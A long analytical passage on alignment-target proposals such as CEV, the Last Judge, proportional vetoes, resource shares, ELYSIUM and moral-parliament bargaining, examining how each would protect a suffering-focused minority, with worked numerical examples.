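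Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, describes other failures in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* (2023). The switch may not work. Reckless people who are sure of their design may remove it. Even a careful team may disable a switch that keeps stopping the AI if they suspect a fault and a rival is about to launch something worse.

Cederborg's main concern is a version in which the judge, too, is an extrapolated person. Suppose the programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, and so extrapolate something that resembles a man called Steve but is not human. This mind sees the error and knows the AI will do terrible things. But because it did not come from a human, it feels uncomfortable overruling a human decision, and lets the AI proceed. Steve would not have felt that way. The programmers could require the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it, but this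 requirement favours minds that would approve of any method that produced them.

Cederborg does not oppose having a judge. He compares the idea to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes every crash harmless. But he thinks a judge could make matters worse for someone with no special connection to the judge. If the judge catches technical faults but accepts a bad goal, the programmers become more likely to build an AI that achieves that goal.

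A refusal would at least prevent whatever the AI was going to do. Yudkowsky says humanity would then be no worse off than before. But existing suffering would continue, and another team could still build an AI without a judge.

### A check by the people who built the AI

Arbital later proposed a longer procedure for the case in which most people are "selfish bastards" who would let themselves own and hurt artificial people. The proposal gives the power to refuse to everyone who contributed to the project:

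1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out a result, leaving out any concern people have about the check that follows.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, who accept or reject the result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not bother about other people's wishes or welfare.
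4. The contributors accept or reject the new result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely, and people have to think again or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The contributors do not all count equally. Their weight could depend on what they achieved, what anyone could reasonably have expected them to achieve, or how much they did relative to what they could have done. The last measure would help a person of modest means who gave all she could, but someone who gave nothing has no weight. A suffering-focused person outside the project can only hope that the contributors share her horror at suffering. One inside it may again be in a minority, since the AI combines the contributors' wishes too.

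The contributors may reject a result only if they find it too horrible to allow in its own right. They may not reject it because they expect to like the fallback better, and the AI removes such calculations before they vote. People who would strongly object to slavery might not find a vast, mostly happy future with a few lives in torment too horrible to allow.

The AI also disregards people's concerns about the check when it works out the first result. This stops the contributors from shaping that result by threatening to refuse it, but it removes a common benefit of vetoes. Legislators often soften a bill to avoid a president's veto. Here the majority has no chance to soften its demands, so the check protects a minority only if the contributors actually refuse.

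If they do, the fallback could make a big difference. Suppose 90 people in 100 want to be God-Emperors and 5 of the other 10 are suffering-focused. If the AI leaves out the 90, the suffering-focused share rises from 5% to 50%. Arbital defends this exclusion as poetic justice, because people who would ignore everyone else if given the chance have no good complaint about being left out themselves.

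Suppose instead that the other 95 people care about others and accept rare torment as the price of a huge, flourishing population. Nothing would exclude them, so the suffering-focused share stays at a twentieth. It could even fall to zero if the AI excluded the suffering-focused people themselves. A strict negative utilitarian with unchecked power might painlessly end all life whether or not anyone agreed. She cares about others' welfare as she understands it, but she would override their wishes. Under Arbital's short summary, the AI excludes only people who act without any concern for others, so she would stay in. The detailed version could mean that people must respect both the wishes and the welfare of others to be included, and on that reading the AI would exclude her.

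### Wishes about other people

A different proposal gives everyone some protection from other people's wishes about them. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that under one form of CEV, a few fanatics who want everyone else punished could end up in control. He proposes that the AI count a wish about any person it extrapolates only if the wish expresses concern for that person's welfare, or if that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to see others suffer fails both conditions, so the AI would ignore it, however many fanatics there are.

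*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates the idea with a harmless case. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer him to be different, they all feel equally strongly about it, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while one that gave him a real say over which wishes about him it adopted would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both give individuals this protection and do what a group wants, which is a reason to give up CEV in its usual form. He regards the protection as necessary for a safe AI, though not sufficient.

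For suffering-focused people, the main gap is that the rule protects only those whom the AI extrapolates. CEV extrapolates living humans, so the rule does not protect a new artificial mind from someone who wants to torture it. Steve may care more about that mind than about his own comfort, and Cederborg noticed that this gives people a way to hurt him. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a LessWrong post, had suggested defining safety as preserving a boundary around each person's body and mind. Cederborg replied that someone who hates Steve could create minds that Steve cares about and secretly hurt them without crossing his boundary.

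A rule about wishes works better here, since the AI would ignore a wish to hurt Steve through other minds. But if the person wanted to torture the same minds because he enjoys it, the AI would count his wish because it is no longer about Steve, and the minds would suffer just as much. The AI would also count the wish of someone who doesn't want anyone to suffer but wants to run a billion simulations in which some minds will suffer just as much.

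The rule might even weaken a ban on torture. Suppose Steve wants the AI to stop Dave from using his computer to torture minds. Steve's wish is partly about Dave, it doesn't express concern for Dave's welfare, and Dave would not approve. Under a strict reading of the rule, the AI would ignore the wish. The AI can count the wish by treating it as one about the victims, but most wishes that restrict somebody could be described in more than one way. Programmers who adopted the rule would have to decide which description matters.

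### A veto in proportion to numbers

None of these checks gives suffering-focused people a veto of their own over the future as a whole. If every individual had one, nothing would survive, because anything a powerful AI might do leaves someone worse off. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 how to limit vetoes so that at least one option always remains. He gave each group the power to strike out a share of the options that depends on its size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, state the rule for a group T among n people who face m options:

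number of options T may strike out = ⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1

Here |T| is the number of people in the group, and the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If 100 people face 100 futures, the part in brackets is 5 for a group of 5, so they may strike out 4. A single person may strike out none, and all 100 together may strike out 99, which leaves one.

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with three options. Sixty people like a best, then b, then c, while forty like b best, then c, then a. A majority vote would choose a, which the forty like least. Under Moulin's rule, each group may strike out one option. The forty strike out a and the sixty strike out c, which leaves b. If the options are terms for ending a war, a is unlikely to stop the fighting, while both sides might accept b.

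The members of a group have to agree on what to strike out. If three of the five suffering-focused people are strict negative utilitarians, who dread a future with trillions of headaches, and the other two care only about torment, their lists of the worst futures may differ. The three may then strike out two futures and the other two may strike out one, which is one fewer in total than all five could strike out if they agreed. Loosening the requirement to agree would bring back the problem of having no options left. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger rule that lets a group strike out an option when each member prefers enough other options to it, even if those options differ between members. Two people who rank three options in opposite orders would then strike out all three. Each rejects their own last choice, and together they reject the middle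 one because each prefers a different option to it.

Even when the veto works, a minority may influence little beyond the few options it excludes. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) mentions procedures that choose a winner from the surviving options by having people cast vetoes one after another or all at once. But other procedures could choose a surviving option that the majority prefers. When Ianovski and Kondratev simulated 100 people with random preferences over 100 options, about 73 per cent of the options survived on average. With 101 options, only 37 per cent did, because each person could veto one option alone.

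### What counts as one future

A single extra option can matter this much because the rule depends on a list of options that somebody has to write. Suppose the five suffering-focused people agree completely and want to strike out every future that contains torment.

| Futures with torment | Futures without torment | Futures the five may strike out | Futures with torment they must leave |
|---|---|---|---|
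| 4 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 96 | 6 | 34 |
| 4 | 960 | 48 | 0 |
| 96 | 4 | 4 | 92 |

The second row could describe the same possibilities as the first, with each future containing torment split into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the spaceships. In the third row, the painless futures are split instead. The five go from complete success to failure and back, although nobody's wishes have changed. The last row is the most worrying because most ways to build what the majority wants might carry some risk of torment.

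Treating near-identical options as one can also hurt a minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI could choose a statement that a divided public can accept. In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one that insults a minority. If the 99 count as a single option, the insult wins under a standard voting rule even if only a slight majority prefers it. If they count separately, a small minority can block the insult, because nearly everything else on the list is better.

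Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the list with a probability distribution over possible statements, and a group's veto covers a share of the total probability. They stress that the voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable. One of their suggestions is to pick voters at random and use the model to predict what each would say. For CEV, this could mean drawing up futures in proportion to how many people want them. If 95 per cent of people want futures that contain rare torment, these would make up about 95 per cent of the total. The other 5 per cent of people could then block only the worst of them.

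*Policy Aggregation* (2024), which deals with combining several people's goals for one AI, measures the options by volume, but volume depends on how someone describes the options. Suppose futures differ only in how many of 10^32 people live in torment, from 10^16 to 10^24, and the five use their veto on the worst 5 per cent. If equal increases in the number of victims take up equal volume, the veto lowers the maximum from 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^23, a 5 per cent reduction. If each tenfold increase takes up equal volume, the maximum falls to about 4 × 10^23, a 60 per cent reduction. Neither scale is obviously right, and under both an enormous number of people could still live in torment.

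A group might also waste or misuse its veto. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should allow, leaving the choice among them for later. They found cases where almost everyone approves of almost every option, but Moulin's original rule leaves only one option, which nobody approves of. In their version, people can help to block an option only if they find it unacceptable. This would stop someone from vetoing good futures to get a slightly better one, but it does not help anyone who finds more futures unacceptable than her share of the veto covers. A more generous rule could not enlarge that share, because Moulin showed that if at least one option must always remain, a group can veto at most a share of the options equal to its share of the population.

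Dong and colleagues prefer another version, in which options that more people approve of are harder to block. That seems fair in many ordinary decisions, and it limits the damage an eccentric group can do. But it would give suffering-focused people the least power over futures that nearly everyone else likes, which are the most likely to come about.

### What other people would block

A proposal for protecting minorities has to protect more than one of them. If any firm 5 per cent could block whatever they found intolerable, strict negative utilitarians could block any populated future that contained even minor pain, which realistically means every populated future. Most people would in turn block the painless end of all life, leaving no outcome the AI could pursue.

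Environmentalists who think wild nature should stay wild could block any attempt to relieve the suffering of wild animals, even under proportional vetoes. Suppose ten of 100 people hold this view, and nine of the 100 possible futures include large-scale help for wild animals. The ten would have nine vetoes, enough to remove all nine of those futures. The five suffering-focused people would have only four, too few to remove even half of the futures in which the animals go on suffering.

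A veto over the AI's actions would be no better for this purpose, because it can only stop the AI from acting. One commenter on the LessWrong post about boundaries accepted that they have a similar limit. When asked about withholding a cure from a dying man, he said this does not violate the man's boundary, because failing to help is not an intrusion. He thought an AI would also need a few positive duties, such as providing food and clean water. Similarly, people who want the AI to treat starving or diseased animals have to win support for that treatment, since they cannot secure it with a veto.

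Like the coherence rule, vetoes are much better suited to preventing new suffering than to ending suffering that already exists. They also favour whoever is content with what happens when the AI does not act. Someone who thinks a world without CEV would contain less suffering than one run by it might block everything, and would have no reason to look for a future that others could accept.

### A veto limited to extreme suffering

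Some of these problems disappear if people can use the veto only against extreme suffering. For example, a rule could let any 5 people in 100 rule out a future because it contains torment, but for no other reason.

| Who holds the veto | A veto over anything | A veto over extreme suffering only |
|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarians | Can block any future with a pinprick in it | Can block torment but must put up with pinpricks |
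| People who think some suffering is too severe to outweigh | Can block torment | Can block torment |
| Environmentalists | Can block help for wild animals | Cannot block that help |
| People who want the wicked to suffer for ever | Can block a future without hell | Cannot block a future without hell |

People who believe in a threshold give up nothing under the limited veto, while groups that would use a general veto to keep suffering going lose that power. The limited veto also fits Yudkowsky's idea that the AI should listen more readily to a narrow "no". Strict negative utilitarians get less than they want, but they still get most of what matters to them if torment accounts for most of the badness in the future. They would have a reason to accept this veto instead of a general one, which would also let others protect practices that cause torment.

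The effect of the veto depends heavily on which suffering it covers. If it covers all extreme suffering, five people could rule out any future that keeps wild animals as they are, since parasites eat some of them alive. Environmentalists would see that as an attack on what they value. If it covers only deliberately inflicted suffering, it leaves out torment that arises as a side effect, as in Vinding's example. A compromise is to cover extreme suffering in beings that people newly create, such as simulated minds and animals on other planets, and leave existing ecosystems to a separate decision. It would also make sense to exempt people who freely choose something agonising and can stop at any time.

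The veto must also allow for accidents. If each of 10^32 people had a 1 in 10^20 chance of a life in torment, about a trillion people would still live in torment, so a veto that allowed no such lives would rule out any population of that size. Most people would insist on a rule that required strong precautions instead, which would bring back the question of how many lives in torment are too many.

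If most people would choose the limited veto after reflection, CEV could adopt it without help from the programmers, and the minority would be safe in any case. If most people would reject it, the programmers would have to impose it, which Yudkowsky refused to do. The veto would make the most difference where the majority does not care enough about torment to propose a ban, but does not mind letting those who do care prevent it.

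## Dividing resources in proportion to numbers

People who control a share of future resources can both stop things and build things within that share, whereas a veto only lets them stop things. An AI could divide all the matter, energy and computing power that humanity can reach into equal portions, one for each person, and help each owner use theirs as their extrapolated self would wish. A group making up 5 per cent of people would then control 5 per cent of these resources, and no majority could vote that share away from them. Nobody would have to settle whether happiness can make up for torment, because people who disagree could each act on their own answer. This arrangement would suit people whose wishes concern their own lives far better than people whose wishes concern what happens to others.

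### Starting from individuals or from everyone together

In 2004, Yudkowsky asked himself why the AI should work out a collective volition and "risk a tyranny of the extrapolated majority" when it could give every individual their own wish. He answered that separate wishes might be a good outcome but are a bad starting point, because choosing them is "a one-way hatch" and people could never switch from them to deciding together.

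A defender of shares could add a rule for changing the division, such as requiring 90 per cent of owners to agree. But that rule would itself be a collective procedure, and the programmers would have to choose the threshold.

The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an owner. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let the majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. If the AI distributes everything on the first day, chimpanzees and any minds created later must either get a share or live on someone else's. Yudkowsky also doubted that a purely individual extrapolation would be good for everyone, since people with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage might turn out not to want what others would call rescue. He also asked, "are you sure you don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority?"

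However, a collective start can also leave people with no way back. In Yudkowsky's own example, a selfish 80 per cent could use the collective procedure to permanently remove the other 20 per cent from it. A suffering-focused person therefore has to compare a collective start, in which her group might win a ban on torment everywhere or get nothing, with a guaranteed 5 per cent share of resources. Suppose she wants as little torment as possible, and torment would otherwise arise evenly across all resources. The collective start is then better for her if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of producing the ban. This comparison leaves out anything her group could gain by trading its share.

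### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that merging people's values is the hardest part of aligning an AI with humanity and may be impossible, so he proposes to avoid it. Each person would get a simulated universe, run by a superintelligence that keeps adjusting it to that person's extrapolated wishes. Another superintelligence would look after the physical world and allocate resources among the simulations. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, and either could later ask for a "divorce".

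These universes would not have to be fair or free of pain. An owner could choose to be a king, a slave or a villain. Whether the villain hurts anyone depends on who else lives there. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but feel nothing, so an owner could be cruel to them without making anyone suffer. He wants people to be free without infringing on the preferences of other sentient beings, but he gives no rule about which minds an owner may create.

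He says that his solution is strictly better for everyone "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents". This excludes not only spiteful people but also anyone who wants to stop a torturer in another universe, since she wants that universe to match its owner's wishes less closely.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), a post on LessWrong, would give each person a separate utopia but limit what they can do with it. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI called an Advocate represents each person and builds their utopia, and people can pool their resources. Every mind that an Advocate creates must consent enthusiastically to being created. The proposal also bans "unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and using a utopia as a weapon against other people.

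These rules would stop Arbital's God-Emperors from torturing unwilling victims. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, replied with a case in which an Advocate follows every rule and still causes terrible suffering. Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate designs OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and therefore consents. OldSteve is miserable because of how his mind works, though nobody tortures him. Steve regards OldSteve as himself and would be horrified by his suffering, and the Advocate can make many copies of OldSteve.

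Roko answered that other AIs could check for aggression and need not be weaker than the Advocates. Cederborg pointed out that he had already assumed perfect enforcement. Roko then suggested hiding Steve's existence from Bob and his Advocate. Cederborg objected that the AI would have to erase Bob's memories of every conversation about Steve, which would make it much harder to extrapolate Bob's wishes.

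Roko conceded that there is no neat boundary between acceptable and unacceptable treatment, but thought the best available one was informed consent, perhaps with a limit on how much of a being's existence could be miserable. Even a limit of 1 per cent would allow a being that lived for 80 years to spend almost ten months in misery.

The consent rule is also hard to apply to animals, because a hen cannot consent enthusiastically to being created, and neither can a human baby. If the AI applied the rule strictly, nobody could breed hens or have children. If it exempted beings that cannot understand the question, owners could create as many animals as they liked, and only the ban on torture would protect those animals.

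### What a share is worth to different people

Without any such limits, dividing resources would let anyone with computing power do anything with it, a rule that Yudkowsky feared a selfish majority might adopt. Suppose 100 people have one unit of resources each, and one of them mainly wants a good life for himself. If the value he gets from r units is r/(r + 0.01), a hundredth of a unit gives him half of everything he could want, and one unit gives him 99 per cent. Owning all 100 units would raise this only to 99.99 per cent, so he loses almost nothing by sharing.

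Now suppose that 5 of the 100 want as little torment as possible. The other 95 do not mind it, and each unit they control produces the same amount of torment. There would be 100 units' worth of torment if the 5 controlled nothing, 95 with equal shares, and none if the 5 controlled everything. In Vinding's vast future, where 10^24 people live in torment, equal shares would leave 9.5 × 10^23 people in torment.

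| What a person wants | How much of it equal shares provide |
|---|---|
| A good life for himself | 99% |
| As many galaxies as possible for himself | 1% |
| As many happy people as possible | 1%, plus whatever other owners create |
| As little torment as possible, with four allies | 5% |
| No torment anywhere | Nothing |

The second row is there because limited resources do not always satisfy selfish wishes. As Forethought points out, a person might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or might collect galaxies for their own sake. He would be as disappointed with his share as many altruists would be with theirs.

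Someone who wants as many happy people as possible also gets little from her own share, but if her neighbour fills a galaxy with monuments to himself, she loses only the happy people who could have lived there. If he fills it with minds in torment, a suffering-focused person regards the result as worse than an empty galaxy. The suffering-focused person also gains little by filling her own share. To a strict negative utilitarian, five empty units are as good as five units full of bliss, so her share is mainly useful for trading with others.

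### Buying less suffering

People can often buy things cheaply from others who hardly value them. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could get most of the coins because he wants them much more than their owners do. Similarly, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it at low cost, a minority could pay them to do so.

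How much an owner must be offered to keep torment out of his share depends on how much he loses by doing so. Suppose safeguards use up some fraction of his resources, he doesn't care about torment either way, and he accepts any offer that covers the loss. The 5 have five units to spend on protecting the other 95.

| Resources that safeguards use up | Cost of protecting all 95 units | Units the 5 can protect | Units left unprotected |
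|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 95 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 95 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 10 | 85 |

The 5 can protect everything as long as safeguards use less than about 5.3 per cent of resources. If the AI instead adds up wishes on capped scales, they stop winning at roughly the same level. Above it, they can still protect part of the future with shares, but they lose completely under the capped sum. However, with shares the safeguards have to come out of their own resources. If safeguards used 5 per cent, the 5 would have only a quarter of a unit left, which would matter little to a strict negative utilitarian but a great deal to someone who also wanted a flourishing life for her children. Each of the 5 would also rather let the other four provide the resources, for the same reasons that people underfund moral public goods.

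The table assumes that the owner loses only resources, and that more resources can make up for the loss. For the man who wants a good life for himself, safeguards that used 5 per cent of his share would lower the value he gets by only about 0.05 percentage points. If he disliked torment even slightly, he might install them without compensation.

But suppose the suffering is part of something he wants, such as a real forest with predators, and a gentler forest would leave him half a percentage point worse off. Because he already has nearly everything that resources can give him, he would need slightly more than one extra unit to compensate. The 5 could compensate only four people like him. If the gentler forest left him a full percentage point worse off, even the whole universe would not compensate him. Abundance therefore makes it easy to prevent suffering that is a side effect, but sometimes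 impossible to compensate an owner for giving up suffering that is part of what he values. The coin collector faces the same obstacle, since some owners refuse to sell for sentimental reasons.

Forethought expects smaller gains from trade when each side wants to fill as much space as possible with one particular thing. Two people who worship different gods cannot share a temple, but either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible is a good partner for suffering-focused people in this respect, because a galaxy can be full of happy people and free of torment, provided that the safeguards require few resources.

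The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, which looks for deals that could benefit people who want to reduce suffering, introduces the idea with an example about deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists own five units of wilderness, which would lose a tenth of its value to them if the animals looked and behaved as before but no longer felt pain. About 0.56 of a unit would compensate them if they used it for more painless wilderness, since 5.56 units at nine tenths of the value are worth as much to them as the original five.

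The other 95 might also use some of their resources for prevention. Forethought expects people to spend more on altruistic aims once they have met their own needs, though it notes that great wealth has not had much of this effect so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what they would earn at a real return of 5 per cent. If the 95 spent 6 per cent of their resources on preventing torment, that would be 5.7 units, more than the 5 own in total. But they might prefer to spend it on art, religion or happy civilisations.

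Roko suggests that owners could also use their shares to stop each other's computations. If one owner used part of their share on a computation, anyone else could stop it by giving up the same amount, and the AI would destroy both amounts. In Vinding's future, one person in 100 million lives in torment. If the AI could stop those lives separately, and each used as much computing power as any other life, the 5 could stop all of them by giving up about a millionth of a unit. If it could stop them only by shutting down the civilisations they live in, the 5 would run out of resources after stopping five of the 95 units.

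Since both sides lose resources, Roko expects them to negotiate instead, and an owner who faced losing a civilisation would have good reason to make it safer. But people could also use this power against each other. Cederborg points out that a 55 per cent majority with modest needs could give up 45 units to destroy everything the other 45 per cent own, and still have ten units to live on. Other people would have reason to fear strict negative utilitarians too, because they have little use for territory and could give up nearly all of theirs. Any market in suffering also gives owners a motive to plan torment just so that someone will give them resources to cancel it.

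### Owners who want unmodified animals

A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, uses an imaginary scenario to describe how dividing resources into shares might affect animals. A well-meaning laboratory builds a superintelligence that follows CEV. The staff know that some bargaining rules give dangerous power to people who want others to suffer, so they leave out anything that works like a veto. They accept that a few people will use their share of resources in ways the staff find hard to tolerate. Rival laboratories are close behind, so the staff cannot shut the AI down and start again.

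The writer asked how confident anyone could be that, after extrapolation, no living person would want to keep part of the Earth in its natural state. Someone might also want to spend the rest of the universe's lifespan on a real farm with live, unmodified animals. One commenter on Roko's post thought everybody would come to prefer virtual worlds, where the laws of physics need not apply, to which Roko replied only "Maybe".

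Even a few such people could greatly increase the number of wild animals. Suppose that there are resources for eight billion habitats, about one for every person alive, and that each can hold as many wild animals as the Earth does now. If one person in 1,000 fills theirs with ordinary wilderness, there will be eight million times as many wild animals as there are now. A suffering-focused 5 per cent would own 400 million habitats and could offer 50 to each of these people. But someone who wants as much wilderness as possible would fill those too, so the contract would have to forbid it.

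*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* also treats nature reserves as a bigger risk than factory farms. People may build parks and rainforests throughout the universe and reproduce the suffering in them, because copying nature exactly is the obvious default. The essay suggests that they could avoid this by making the animals unable to feel or by turning them all into peaceful herbivores, but this would take deliberate effort. Michael Dickens (2026) makes the same distinction in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*. He expects a superintelligence to resolve the conflict over meat with cheap synthetic meat, but considers the conflict between the wish for nature to exist and the suffering of wild animals harder to resolve.

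Extrapolation should help with people who would copy nature out of carelessness, since they would learn what their reserves contained and what the alternatives were. It would help less with people who know about the pain and think that a forest without it is fake. Dickens guesses that a deep solution to alignment, such as CEV, has an 80 per cent chance of being good for animals. But even if it were good for animals on the whole, a few owners could still keep a great many of them in misery.

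The forum contributor hoped that happy animals would far outnumber the suffering ones, and that most people would give up the suffering in exchange for something they valued more. The writer found this unsatisfying and thought the prospects for negative utilitarians were bleak. People who think some suffering is too severe to be outweighed would not be much comforted either.

### A common floor

The alternative to compensating owners one by one is a floor, a list of things that nobody may do to any being, even with their own resources. If safeguards use 10 per cent of resources, the 5 can cover safeguards for only 50 of the other 95 units, but a floor would protect all of them. It would also bind owners whom no offer could persuade. Those owners would lose something without compensation. Forethought warns more generally that a majority may ban things it does not care about but a minority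 values highly, and the person who wants a farm with unmodified animals is in a minority too.

If the programmers write the list, they are writing the kind of bill of rights that Yudkowsky refused to include. If everyone decides on it together, the AI is again combining people's wishes, which Yampolskiy hoped to avoid. Roko would have people negotiate the list, with help from AIs, when they set up the system. Roko also expects them to bargain over what rights they have in one another's utopias, and admits having no fully satisfactory answer.

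Still, people may find it easier to agree on a floor if they know they will each receive a share. Suppose that in the earlier scoring model for the coherence rule, a strength of 10 represents how much a person would mind losing their whole share, and that the 5 care that much about banning torment. If the safeguards use 5 per cent of everyone's resources and the other 95 mainly want good lives for themselves, each of the 95 objects with a strength of about 0.005. The ban then scores 49, well above the bar of 20. If the 95 instead want as many galaxies as possible, each objects with a strength of 0.5. The score falls to −45 and the ban fails.

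A floor is easier to secure before the division, when nobody owns anything and people can agree to it as a condition of receiving their shares. If the AI hands out the shares first and leaves no way to change the rules, the 5 will have to buy protection from each owner separately, and any owner can refuse.

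## Negotiation between delegates

When people divide the future into shares, each owner controls their own share and can refuse any trade. Delegates who negotiate over the whole future at once have more to offer one another. A delegate who cares most about one issue can concede others, so a small group may win a rule that binds everyone. But this gives the same bargaining power to small groups who want others to suffer.

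### A parliament in one person's head

Bostrom (2009) introduced the idea in *Moral uncertainty* to address a different problem, how a person should act when she does not know which moral theory is right. He suggests that she imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain for one another's support and vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives egoism a probability of 90 per cent and total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, 10 per cent, she will mostly live for herself. But the utilitarian delegates can give up their say on most matters in return for what they want most, so she might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

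Under ordinary majority voting, the 90 egoists would have no reason to offer the other 10 anything. Bostrom therefore adds "an extra trick", in which the delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates do not know this, so they make concessions to reduce their risk of losing the lottery.

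Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the proposal in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, or propose new compromises. In one example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, and 20 follow a strict rule against pork, so 50 find the linguine acceptable. Only the remaining 10 care about the clams. Yet Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because hardly anyone objects to it strongly and the 10 have good reason to bargain votes away from the linguine.

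### A delegate for every person

Arbital adapts the model to CEV by having delegates represent people instead of theories. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, by Thomas Cederborg, describes the result as a parliament in which extrapolated delegates for billions of humans vote once on which AI should take over.

Deciding everything in a single vote avoids the cycles that can arise when majorities choose between pairs of options. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A single vote also lets delegates see what they could trade. Newberry and Ord admit that a human could hardly work out the result of so large a negotiation, but a superintelligence might.

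The lottery trick is harder to use in CEV. Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would eventually see through it, whereas imaginary delegates believe whatever we stipulate. CEV is supposed to consult people as they would be if they knew what the AI knows, including how it counts votes. To keep the trick, the designers would have to build delegates that know a person's informed wishes but not the voting rule. Alternatively, the AI could hold a real lottery, but then a future that nearly everyone dreads might win.

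### Giving up a delay to get a ban

Suppose the usual 100 people, 5 of them suffering-focused, must decide whether to ban extreme suffering in any mind that people create. They must also decide whether to wait a thousand years before settling other galaxies, to learn more about which minds can suffer. The 5 want both the ban and the delay but care far more about the ban. The other 95 would find the ban a slight nuisance and the delay a terrible waste. The numbers are invented, and each side rates outcomes from 0 (its worst) to 100 (its best).

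| Outcome | Worth to each of the 5 | Worth to each of the 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and delay | 100 | 0 |
| Ban, no delay | 90 | 98 |
| Delay, no ban | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 100 |

If everyone votes for their own favourite, the delegates expect a 5 per cent chance of the top row and a 95 per cent chance of the bottom row. That is worth 5 to the minority and 95 to the majority. The suffering-focused delegates offer to drop the delay if the others accept the ban. This deal is worth 90 to the minority and 98 to the majority, so both sides do better and all 100 delegates vote for it.

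The majority gains from the deal only if the ban takes less than 5 points from them, which is close to the level at which the minority stopped winning with capped scales and with equal shares. If the ban took 10 points instead of 2, the majority would get 90 from the deal and prefer the lottery. When a full ban would take more than 5 points, the delegates could still agree on a narrower one. If the full ban meant a loss of 10 points, the majority would accept one that covered up to half the galaxies.

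The 5 also need the parliament to negotiate both questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show this with Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The choice about the money matters most under one theory, and the choice about killing matters most under the other. Under the bargaining rule, she tosses a coin for each question if she decides them separately, but if she decides them together, she follows each theory on the question that matters most under it. By the same reasoning, a parliament that considered the ban alone would give the 5 only a 5 per cent chance of getting it.

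### How the baseline decides the bargain

The deal over the delay is only one of many that both sides would accept. The 5 would prefer even a ban covering 6 per cent of the galaxies to the lottery. A bargaining rule has to choose, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the standard one, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the negotiation baseline, the outcome each side assumes will follow if they do not agree. For every possible agreement, it multiplies together what each side gains over that baseline, and it picks the agreement with the largest product. When the sides differ in size, it raises each gain to the power of that side's share:

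product = (gain of the 5)^0.05 × (gain of the 95)^0.95

Multiplying all of one side's numbers by a thousand would multiply every product by the same factor, so the same agreement would still win. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing a suffering-focused person's units with anyone else's, which was the main difficulty with adding up wishes.

But Nash bargaining does need a baseline for measuring each side's gains. Suppose the ban covers a fraction x of the galaxies and there is no delay. The 5 get 90x and the 95 get 100 − 2x. With the lottery as the baseline, their gains are 90x − 5 and 5 − 2x, and the product is largest when x is about 0.18. Other baselines give very different results.

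| If they do not agree | Worth to the 5 | Worth to the 95 | What the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its own worst outcome | 0 | 0 | Ban everywhere, no delay |
| A lottery among all 100 decides | 5 | 95 | Ban in 18% of galaxies, no delay |
| The majority does as it likes | 0 | 100 | Neither |
| The ban and the delay both apply | 100 | 0 | Ban everywhere, and the delay |

Each side's wishes are the same in every row. A side does well if it has little to lose when the talks fail, and the choice of baseline determines which side that is. The second row is low partly because the calculation counts each side's size twice, in the lottery odds and in the exponents. With equal exponents, the same lottery would lead to a ban everywhere.

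In a strike, the baseline is what will happen if talks fail, a fact that both the union and the employer can estimate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact for theories in a person's head, because no talks between them ever really break down, so we can only look for a baseline that gives sensible results. The designers of CEV would be in the same position, because they would choose what the AI does if the delegates fail to agree.

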